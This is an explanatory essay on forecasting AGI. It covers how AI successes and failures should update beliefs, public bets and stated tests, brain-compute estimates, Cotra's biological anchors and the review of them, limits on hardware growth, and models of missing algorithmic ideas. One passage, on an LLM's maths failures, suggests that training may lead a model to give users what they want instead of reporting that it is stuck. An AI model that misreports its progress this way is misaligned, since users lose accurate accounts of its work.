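A simple probability model with two hypotheses shows how one observation leads to both updates. The first hypothesis is that the system is general, and the second is that the behaviour requires generality. Suppose that before seeing the behaviour, we give these hypotheses independent probabilities of 10% and 80%. A general system would show the behaviour 90% of the time. A system that isn't general would never show it if the behaviour requires generality, and would show it half the time otherwise.

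| Is the system general? | Does the behaviour require generality? | Probability before | Chance of the behaviour | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 8% | 90% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 2% | 90% | 10% |
| No | Yes | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| No | No | 18% | 50% | 50% |

We get the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The probability that the system is general rises from 10% to 50%, and the probability that the behaviour requires generality falls from 80% to 40%. Someone who was certain from the start that the behaviour requires generality would have become certain that the system was general.

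Further successes of the same kind add little evidence of generality. If a general system has a 90% chance of the next success and the other remaining kind of system has an 80% chance, that success raises the probability of generality only from 50% to 53%. Benson-Tilsen made a similar point in the 2025 exchange. He argued that LLMs doing more and more with what humans already know is not mounting evidence for general intelligence over the explanations that earlier LLMs had not ruled out. He added that he was unsure of this reasoning and that it might be badly flawed.

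Demski accepts part of the argument, having expected a machine this fluent to have much more "actual understanding", but also takes seriously the possibility that no further update is needed. The first aeroplanes were poor ones, and understanding may likewise arrive a few years after fluency.

Demski's main worry is that a sceptic can explain away any AI success by deciding afterwards that the behaviour never required generality and that a less general system would have shown it anyway. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so no observation can change the sceptic's mind. Demski compares this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of using God to explain whatever science has not explained yet. Creativity, for example, is easy to keep redefining as whatever AI can't do. Sceptics can avoid this by naming behaviours that they think do require generality, before any machine shows them.

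### Why failure is ambiguous too

Demski once discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with an LLM. It explained the textbook material without any mistake that Demski could find, but made basic errors when the questions were slightly unusual. When Demski asked it to prove new theorems, its proofs often assumed the conclusion.

There are several possible explanations. Training may have taught the model to give users what they ask for instead of reporting that it is stuck. The model may have answered too quickly, or it may have been too small. Or LLMs may only be able to apply ideas to cases close to ones they have already seen. Only this last explanation counts much against the method sense.

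The harness can also be responsible, as Astra's very different scores on the same puzzle games show.

In 2025, sceptics often mentioned that Claude could not finish Pokémon, a children's video game. Some people blamed a lack of agency (the ability to pursue a goal competently over a long time), some blamed a lack of long-term memory, and others thought developers just hadn't trained it on such tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months, and in June Claude Fable finished a later version in about 50 hours. The limit was temporary, but either a fix to a general weakness or more practice at games could explain the success.

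The absence of a success is informative only to the extent that we would expect to have heard of one, and sometimes nobody has made a serious attempt. Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party by the end of 2026, and in August could not tell whether it already could. An agent might manage it if somebody spent more on the harness and computing time than the party is worth. Cotra was confident that no AI had organised a wedding with 100 guests, because there is money in doing so and the news would have spread.

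A failure is stronger evidence against S if testers have ruled out other causes. Suppose a quick trial would fail 60% of the time if S is true and 90% of the time if S is false. A failure then divides the odds on S by 1.5. If testers improve the harness, train the model for the task and run many attempts, the chance of failure might fall to 20% if S is true and 80% if S is false. A failure would then divide the odds by four.

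The remedy that works is also evidence. If a better harness is enough, the model already had the ability, which supports the model sense. If the model needs much more training with known procedures, this supports the method sense but counts against the model sense for that ability.

### What people said would change their minds

Adele Lopez, who read Benson-Tilsen's earlier essay, suggested three things that might surprise him: an LLM solving a mathematical problem by introducing a useful new definition, an LLM reasoning correctly with an unfamiliar concept after a few examples, and an image model understanding anatomy well enough to redraw a photographed person in a new pose.

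Benson-Tilsen replied that he wanted more context, because a simple script can print a long list of definitions, some of which will probably be new and useful. He would be more impressed by an LLM that arrived at a standard definition of curvature before any human had, or by one that had never read about angular momentum, a measure of rotation, but could answer questions about it after seeing some examples. He told another reader that the decisive sign would be a model producing new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needs them.

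Benson-Tilsen later gave up the angular momentum test because it was unclear which related ideas testers would also have to remove from the training text, and because he would not be very surprised if a near-future model passed. He changed the standard before anyone had met it and kept the condition about the rate and quality of new concepts, which weakens the objection a critic could raise that this is exactly the retreat Demski worries about.

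In 2025 he predicted that in the next few years LLMs probably would not produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, or do insightful science on their own. He also predicted that an LLM with training data equivalent to only ten times the books a well-read person has read by the age of 40 probably would not match the leading models of the time. In August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier, in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, divided AI's recent mathematical results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. Neither kind of result would contradict the 2025 prediction about concepts, but Schneier was writing before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

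Cole Wyeth, another sceptic, cared more about agency. If LLMs became competent agents, Wyeth would put at least 75% on short timelines. Asked to be specific, Wyeth chose a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. In early 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but warned against taking the number literally because there were few very long tasks and the human times for them were often guesses. Wyeth had also bet on task lengths with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, and conceded the bet in *@Daniel Kokotajlo easily won our bet on task lengths*.

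Benson-Tilsen would have given the same result much less weight. He expected reinforcement learning to produce some agency from what LLMs could already do, and would not have been very surprised to see LLMs manage vending machines. Competent agency therefore has a high likelihood ratio for Wyeth and a ratio close to 1 for Benson-Tilsen.

Another participant thought LLMs lacked little besides long-term memory and continual learning. Benson-Tilsen replied that an LLM trained continually with current methods would still not form new concepts as quickly as people do. Developers could test these views by adding continual learning to LLMs, and if the old failures remained, the participant would be wrong.

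Demski said that seeing no "crazy stuff" by about 2030, when spending on computing power can no longer keep growing at its present rate, would be some evidence against deep learning. With the 70% and 10% used earlier, the absence of AGI by the end of 2030 would divide the odds of S by three. The 83% for P(S) implied by Demski's original forecast would fall to about 63%, so missing the deadline alone would not settle the matter. By the end of the exchange, Demski had lowered the forecast to about 30% without any new observation, after thinking through how much would have to go right in time.

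Others have committed to narrower tests. In March 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt offered 3 to 1 odds that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own that match the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Those odds make sense only for someone at least 75% sure of winning. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

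In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, forecasts when AI could do parts of the researcher's own job. The researcher gives a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI could analyse supplied data and write a publishable article about it, even with two rounds of comments from staff, and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028. Tasks like this are a useful test because developers are unlikely to train a model for one person's duties, and the work has to be good enough for that person to want to use it.

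### The Marcus and Brundage bet

The broadest of these commitments dates from 30 December 2024, when Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, and if Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet makes sense only for someone who is at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result only decides who picks the charity.

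The terms make failure somewhat less ambiguous. A task counts if the judges think AI could do it with about $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

| Task | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters | Open: the judges would need to test it |
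| Do the same for a new novel | Open: the judges would need to test it |
| Write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with nothing invented | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Close |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Open: the judges would need to test it |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Close, but reliability is in doubt |
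| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No sign of success by August |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No sign of success by August |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human help | Disputable |
| Translate 20 published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Close |

Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games are good evidence for the video game task, although the agents' results at Slay the Spire 2 suggest that AI may not manage "almost any" game. On code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half of the time on suitable tasks that would take a person years or decades. For a 90% success rate, it predicts only tasks that would take a person hours or days. The shorter horizon matters more because the bet requires reliable code.

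The evidence on the two exceptional writing tasks is weaker but points the other way. In August, Cotra still called AI agents' writing poor, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* treated an AI winning a Pulitzer as hypothetical.

The mathematician who led the work on the Riemann hypothesis guided Claude towards the approach, so the judges could disagree about whether there was "little or no" human involvement. The finished proof was in a form a computer can check, which makes the translation task look feasible. But the bet requires 20 successes out of 20 on other people's papers.

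If AI fails both exceptional writing tasks, Brundage needs it to succeed at all eight others, including the Nobel-calibre discoveries, so he could easily lose with seven. Both men agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, but seven would be little evidence against it, because most people could never win a Pulitzer or a Nobel Prize.

### Consequences instead of tests

Another approach is to bet on AGI's economic effects. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on explosive growth, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States rises by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Only growth above the previous peak counts, which excludes recovery from a slump. The odds are fair to someone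 who gives such growth a 20% chance and values a dollar equally in both outcomes. Developers can't train a model to score well on GDP as they can on a benchmark, but AGI might exist for years before the economy grew that fast.

Cotra proposed a self-sufficient AI population in Planned Obsolescence as a milestone that would be harder to dispute than "AGI". This is a set of AI systems, with the machines and infrastructure they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems would have to maintain power stations, mine quartz, manufacture chips and operate the robots that do all this. Early in 2026, Cotra thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

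Someone who says AGI is already here may still find that forecast absurd, so the milestone exposes a disagreement that the word "AGI" hides. Reaching the milestone also depends on whether people put AI in charge of the factories, which Cotra regards as an advantage because companies in the AI industry will probably race to do so. For a time, it may be unclear whether the few people still doing occasional jobs are replaceable. Even an undisputed success in the 2030s would be little evidence of whether the methods of 2026 were enough, because someone might have found a new method by then.

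### How strongly each observation should count

In the table, evidence is weak if its likelihood ratio is below 2, moderate from 2 to 5, and strong above 5. For evidence against the claim, the ratio is inverted. These are rough judgements, and they assume that testers report failures as well as successes.

| Observation | Sense | If it happens | If it doesn't, despite serious attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
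| A high score on a test that developers trained for | Method | Weak evidence for | Moderate evidence against |
| Correct proofs of unpublished results | Model | Strong for mathematical ability, weak for generality | Moderate against |
| Good work in an unfamiliar job, without special training | Model and method | Strong for | Moderate against |
| A better harness turns failure into success | Model | Strong for that ability | Moderate against |
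| More training with known procedures turns failure into success | Method | Moderate for, but counts against the model sense | Moderate against |
| A model keeps improving at a new job for months, using known procedures | Method | Strong for | Moderate against |
| New concepts of a human scientist's quality, at a similar rate | Method | Strong for | Weak at first, stronger each year |
| The abilities of a 2025 LLM from ten times a well-read person's books | Method | Moderate for | Weak against |
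| Eight of the ten Marcus and Brundage tasks by the end of 2027 | Model and method | Strong for | Weak against |
| AGI by the end of 2030 | Method | Strong for | Moderate against |
| A self-sufficient AI population, or 15% growth in a year, by the end of 2033 | Method | Moderate for, since the method may be new | Weak against |
| Someone trains and runs an AGI on computers that existed in 2026 | Hardware | Settles the question | Weak against, since the right program may be missing |

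## Is there already enough hardware?

The hardware sense is the easiest of the three to quantify. Engineers know how fast a chip does arithmetic, and biologists know roughly how many cells and connections a brain has. But comparing these figures is only useful if arithmetic on a chip can do the work of brain cells, which some people deny.

### Can a computer do what a brain does?

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that minds don't depend on a particular material. An octopus has a very different nervous system from a human, yet it can probably feel pain, so pain can't simply be a certain event in human brain cells. Putnam thought a state is pain because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it leads the animal to do. Something made of silicon could have states with the same roles, just as a clock can run on sand, a spring or a quartz crystal. Philosophers call this multiple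 realisability.

Whether a system is an AGI depends only on what it can do. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer might answer all questions in Chinese correctly, but denied that it would understand them, since a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. This is a serious objection to conscious computers, but not to AI that matches people at cognitive tasks, because a simulated calculation still gives the correct sum. Someone can therefore believe both that no chip will ever feel anything and that existing chips could run an AGI.

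The physicist Roger Penrose objects to the claim about abilities too. His argument, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could apply them. For any formal system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that is true exactly if the system can't prove it. A system that proved its own such sentence would contradict itself, so if the system is consistent, it can't prove the sentence, and the sentence is true. Penrose argues roughly as follows.

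1. Suppose that some computer program can establish exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can.
2. Mathematicians can see that their own methods are sound, so they can see that the program never proves a contradiction.
3. They can therefore see that the program's Gödel sentence is true.
4. The program can't prove that sentence.

Penrose concluded that no program matches human mathematicians, so the brain must use some physical process that a computer can't simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this process might involve quantum effects in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside brain cells.

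Most logicians who have written about the argument reject it, usually at the second step. Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* the program is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the program can prove that much itself. To do better, mathematicians would have to know that the program is consistent. A program equivalent to a mathematician's brain would be too complicated for anyone to inspect and be sure. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded in 1967 that we might be machines without being able to find out which ones. Alan Turing had already pointed out in 1947 that the theorem restricts machines that never make mistakes, whereas mathematicians make many.

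Even if Penrose is right that only humans can see certain truths, a computer can still, in principle, prove everything that a formal system can. An AGI could do almost everything people do without needing those truths.

### How much arithmetic would replace a brain?

Researchers measure computation in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or multiplication, and a machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, or FLOP/s. The numbers are so large that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

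In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He chose the retina because robots already did a similar job. He estimated that a computer could detect edges and motion as well as a retina with about a billion operations per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger, so his estimate for the whole brain was 10^14 operations per second.

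In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain, which he summarises in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He gives most weight to counting signals between brain cells. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between cells, and each cell sends perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals per second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce each signal's effect, matching the whole brain requires 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks learning and slower chemical signals probably don't add much.

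His second method extends Moravec's, which left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to different light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina alone, or 10^16 to 10^20 when scaled to the whole brain. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence that his first range is too low, but a similar calculation from the visual cortex gives 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, and he describes some of its inputs as very made-up.

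The third method is based on the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so an ideal computer with the same power supply could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the brain's work is unlikely to require more than this, though the figure isn't a strict limit because the brain may not compute in the same way. The fourth method infers computing power from how much information the brain moves around. Its estimates range from about 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not check them.

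Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be necessary. Both judgements assume the right software. The figures are also estimates of how much computing power should be enough, so a more efficient design than the brain's could need much less.

According to Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and OpenAI's data centre at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 of them in 2026, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

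| Estimate for one brain | FLOP/s | Blackwell chips per brain | Brains the Abilene site could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10^14 | 0.04 | 11 million |
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 0.4 | 1.1 million |
| Carlsmith, top of the range from counting signals | 10^17 | 40 | 11,000 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10^21 | 400,000 | 1 |

Even the requirement in the last row fits into one data centre. But chips reach these speeds only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, and most synapses are inactive at any moment. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that graphics chips would waste much of their capacity on such scattered signals. Memory may be a bigger constraint than arithmetic. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, which is the memory of more than 500 Blackwell chips, although the arithmetic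 might need only one.

#### The case for a gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, who expects AGI to come from an algorithm more like the brain's, thinks these requirements are far too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of that year could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. Its graphics card, an RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

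Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's count of signals but puts it at no more than 10^14 per second, and thinks 1 FLOP per signal is plenty. He then divides by perhaps another 100, because simulating a machine's parts takes much more computation than doing the same job directly. For example, a laptop can multiply two numbers in one step, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes many more steps. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz PC to imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo games console perfectly, although the console ran about a thousand times slower. Less exact imitations by other people had run the games well on 25-megahertz machines.

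Byrnes argues that the brain has learned at most about 100 billion bits of information, far fewer bits than it has synapses. That is 12.5 gigabytes, about half of the graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

The general principle is sound, but we can't work out the size of the saving from it. Byrnes says he gives no justification for the factor of 100, and nobody can measure it without knowing the brain's algorithm. Still, his conclusion doesn't depend heavily on it, since 10^14 FLOP/s is already close to what the card can do. The memory estimate matters more, because if an AGI needed a byte for every synapse, the gaming PC's memory would be too small by a factor of about 4,000.

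### Training takes much more than running

A newborn's brain can't do a job, and neither can an untrained network. For LLMs, a simple rule gives the approximate cost of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The parameters are the network's weights, and a token is a word or word fragment. When the network processes a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP, so the total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

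GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, which gives a total of 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Running the model takes only 2 FLOP per parameter, or 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, so the compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough for it to read or write 900 billion tokens.

By Nesov's estimates, the largest models of 2024, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the Abilene site could train a model with 4 × 10^27 FLOP in three and a half months. That is more than 12,000 times the computation used to train GPT-3. Nesov thinks a model that uses only a small part of its network on each token would make the best use of this computation with about 1.7 trillion active parameters and 400 trillion training tokens. The datasets that developers had disclosed contained at most 40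 trillion tokens. Developers can train a model on the same text about five times with little loss, but that would provide only half the tokens needed. The supply of text may therefore limit this kind of training before hardware does.

Brains learn from far less data than LLMs do. Byrnes points out that the ratio of the computation for training a mind to the computation for running it is about seven orders of magnitude lower when estimated from brains than when extrapolated from LLMs, and he has no good explanation for the difference. Any estimate of the hardware needed to train an AGI therefore depends on an assumption about how efficiently it learns.

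### The 2020 forecast from biology

Ajeya Cotra made that assumption explicit in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that transforms the economy, and when somebody could afford it. Because nobody knew the amount, she used six "biological anchors", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines.

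The lifetime anchor is everything a human brain computes from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is everything that all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. Three further anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use trends in machine learning to estimate how many examples it needs. They differ in their "horizon", the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network improved it, which might be a second in a game of reflexes or a year in running a company. The sixth anchor uses the amount of information in the human genome to set the network's size.

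To see how much the choice matters, suppose the network needs 10^13 training examples and 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, the latter figure coming from Alexander's earlier summary, *Biological Anchors*. The training compute is the product of these two numbers and the horizon in seconds. The lifetime anchor uses 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. For the evolution anchor, CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives Cotra's median.

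| Anchor | Approximate FLOP | Compared with a run of 4 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^24 | 4,000 times less |
| Network with a horizon of one second | 10^29 | 25 times more |
| Network with a horizon of one hour | 4 × 10^32 | 90,000 times more |
| Network with a horizon of one year | 3 × 10^36 | 800 million times more |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 25 trillion times more |

If an AI could learn as efficiently as a child, developers passed the necessary amount of computation years ago, but no hardware now in prospect will be enough if it has to repeat evolution. Cotra weighted each anchor, combined the results with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and got a median date in the early 2050s.

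#### Do brains and computers use computation in the same way?

Yudkowsky thought the whole method was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a partly imaginary dialogue, he compares computation with energy. The brain consumes about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy very differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that a forecast based on computation seems more plausible only because we know less about that difference.

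Yudkowsky notes that a brain cell can send at most about 200 signals per second, so the brain has to do many things at once, while a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one with the same total number of steps, but the reverse is often impossible. He adds that the computing power AGI requires depends on how much people know about building minds, and that this knowledge generally increases. He therefore expected the estimates to be too high, and AGI to come sooner than the 2050s by a route the report did not describe.

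The objection is strong against using an estimate of the brain's computation to predict when AGI will arrive, but weaker against the claim that enough hardware already exists. If chips can do some things much more efficiently than brain cells, existing machines are more likely to be enough.

#### What the forecast got right and wrong

In February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed Cotra's forecast. Cotra had predicted that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and came close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. The forecast's big mistake was its estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result.

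Cotra's main source for this rate was a study of six image-recognition models. The computation needed to match the 2012 model fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or by half about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress would be slower on a broader task and assumed a halving every two to three years. But later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where the easy improvements are not yet used up. According to Epoch AI's figures, algorithms for leading models have become about three times as efficient each year, compared with 1.7 times in the image-recognition study and less than that in Cotra's assumption.

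Multiplying this by the growth in hardware gives a 10.7-fold annual increase in developers' effective computation, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecast. An increase of twelve orders of magnitude would take about 22 years at the forecast's rate and less than 12 at the faster one. John Crox put Epoch's numbers into a later version of the model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the forecast.

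Yudkowsky had attacked the same assumption in 2021. He pointed out that if algorithms improved as slowly as the report assumed, researchers with the techniques of 2006 could have matched any AI of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computing power, a conclusion he did not believe.

Alexander thinks the review vindicates much of Cotra's method, because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a forecast that looks sensible today. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disagrees. It notes that nematodes, which are tiny worms, account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, and argues that a method that gives weight to such a number can't be trusted with the others. Alexander answers that the high and low anchors cancel out, so omitting them hardly changes the result. The paper also attributes much of the recent speed-up to models that reason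 at length before they answer. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers this change too small to count as the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected.

David Schneider-Joseph found another weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had guessed that AI would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar result in 2000 or 2040, so they were weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

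The forecast's inputs can be checked against events, but its anchors cannot, because there is no agreement yet that AGI has arrived. The review's only evidence for the 2030 date is that many people now expect AGI at about that time. This is a much weaker test than the one the spending forecast passed, especially because some of those people got their expectations from models like Cotra's.

### How long can the growth continue?

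If existing hardware isn't enough, it matters how quickly people can build more. Demski's forecast that the yearly chance of superintelligence will fall steeply after 2030 relies on Nesov's calculation of what hardware growth costs.

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computing accounts for growth of about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending accounts for the rest. A leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026. At the same pace, it would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 figure just about possible, but not the 2030 figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops rising, growth falls to 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the roughly 2,000-fold increase projected for 2022 to 2028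 would take 22 years.

In a forecast based on growth in computation, the yearly chance of AGI would peak and then fall as that growth slows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation has a 20% chance of leading to AGI. At 3.55-fold annual growth, developers get a little over half of a tenfold increase each year, so the yearly chance is about 12%. At 1.4-fold growth, it is about 3%. The chance of AGI by 2030 can therefore be high while the chance in any single year afterwards is low, even if the methods have not changed.

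The change may be less abrupt than this. One reply to Nesov estimates growth of about 1.56-fold a year after spending levels off, because chip factories would keep expanding and chipmakers would have to accept lower profits. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of 22. Another commenter expects that a hardware slowdown won't obviously slow AI until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to make full use of the hardware they have.

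Better algorithms might make up for some of the lost hardware, but perhaps not for long. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes 2025 research that concluded that most of the measured progress in training LLMs came from a few methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computation. Such a method might double efficiency in a small experiment and improve it a thousandfold in a very large one. If the research is right, part of the threefold yearly gain from algorithms comes from growth in hardware, and would shrink if that growth slowed.

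Construction takes time as well. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Data centres that use more than a gigawatt of power, the output of a large power station, can take longer. Meta's Hyperion site, for example, has a lead time of four to five years. A company that wants much more computing power in 2030 has to commit money well before it knows how good the models of 2029 will be.

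The Epoch AI figures in Alexander's review roughly match Nesov's account of the pace so far. In these figures, training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, including changes in how long developers train their models. But the figures are based on data from 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans for the next few years, so we can't use them to test whether growth will fall as steeply around 2030 as Demski expects.

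### What would enough hardware prove?

Moravec's first forecast was a test of what hardware can do without the right program. In 1988 he estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that AI of human ability would arrive at around the same time. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, as *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* notes, but nobody knew what program to run on them to produce such AI.

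He may have set the requirement too low, but the same thing could happen wherever he had set it. Even if everyone agreed that one Blackwell chip can do as much as a brain, P(S), the probability that known methods are enough, would hardly change. The chance of AGI soon if those methods are *not* enough should increase, because whoever finds the right algorithm would not have to wait for new machines.

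By Carlsmith's judgement, there is at least a 90% chance that a site like Abilene can do enough arithmetic to run one AGI, given the right program and enough memory. The hardware sense also requires that existing machines can train one, and no comparable probability is available for that. If the program learned with as few operations as a child, and developers could divide the work perfectly among all the chips, the site could do the arithmetic for 32 years of learning in about 40 minutes. But a child's experiences come in order, and many depend on what the child did before, so even a program that efficient might take far longer to train.

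## Do today's learning methods contain the necessary ideas?

A data center like the one in Abilene could perform as many operations in less than an hour as a human brain does while growing up, but developers have no program that learns with as few operations as a child does. Anyone who believes that today's learning methods contain the ideas needed for AGI must think either that these methods will become as efficient as a child or that they can reach AGI without that efficiency. In their 2025 exchange, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked Abram Demski for evidence to support this belief.

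### The presumption that something is missing

Benson-Tilsen's own argument has five steps.

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A machine doesn't contain these ideas by default, so without further evidence we should presume that AGI is a long way off.
3. There is no strong body of evidence that people already have all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be very uncertain about how much is missing, though recent progress should shorten our estimates somewhat.
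5. Uncertainty of this kind spreads a forecast over many decades.

He uses "ideas" to mean things as basic as search, probability distributions and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he argues that such ideas depend largely on a few deep thinkers and that many of the ideas have to come in sequence. Developers have greatly increased their computing power but not the supply of such thinkers, and adding people barely speeds up work that has to be done in order.

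The essay also suggests how to turn this into a forecast, using Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for the last of k events that arrive at a constant average rate. If k ideas are missing and r arrive per year, the chance of having them all within t years is

1 − e^(−rt) × [1 + rt + (rt)²/2! + … + (rt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

The table assumes one idea per decade, purely as an illustration.

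| Ideas still missing | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 96% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% | 73% |
| Equal chance of 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 12% | 48% | 89% |

In the last row, almost four fifths of the five-year chance comes from the case where only one idea is missing. A confident forecast of AGI by 2030 therefore needs positive evidence that at most one idea is missing. Benson-Tilsen's own estimates in the essay, which he treats as little better than guesses, are a 3% to 10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40% to 45% in the roughly 45 years after that.

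Demski accepts the first step but expects the ideas to be easier to find. He agrees that silicon contains no ideas by default, but points out that a bridge becomes far more likely once people are trying to build one, and that the same reasoning would have shown every bridge to be a long way off. Benson-Tilsen replies that to predict completion within a few years, one must also know what a bridge requires and how much of that the builders have worked out. Both are right. We can't predict a date just from the presumption that silicon contains no ideas, or just from the fact that many people are working on the problem, so most of the dispute is about the third step.

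### What evolution had that developers lack

The necessary ideas must be possible to find, because evolution found them. Suppose a mutation slightly changes how brain cells adjust their connections. Its effects build up over a childhood, and it spreads if the resulting adults have more surviving children. Natural selection acts on the whole life, so the mutation can spread whether it improves thoughts that last half a second or plans that take five years.

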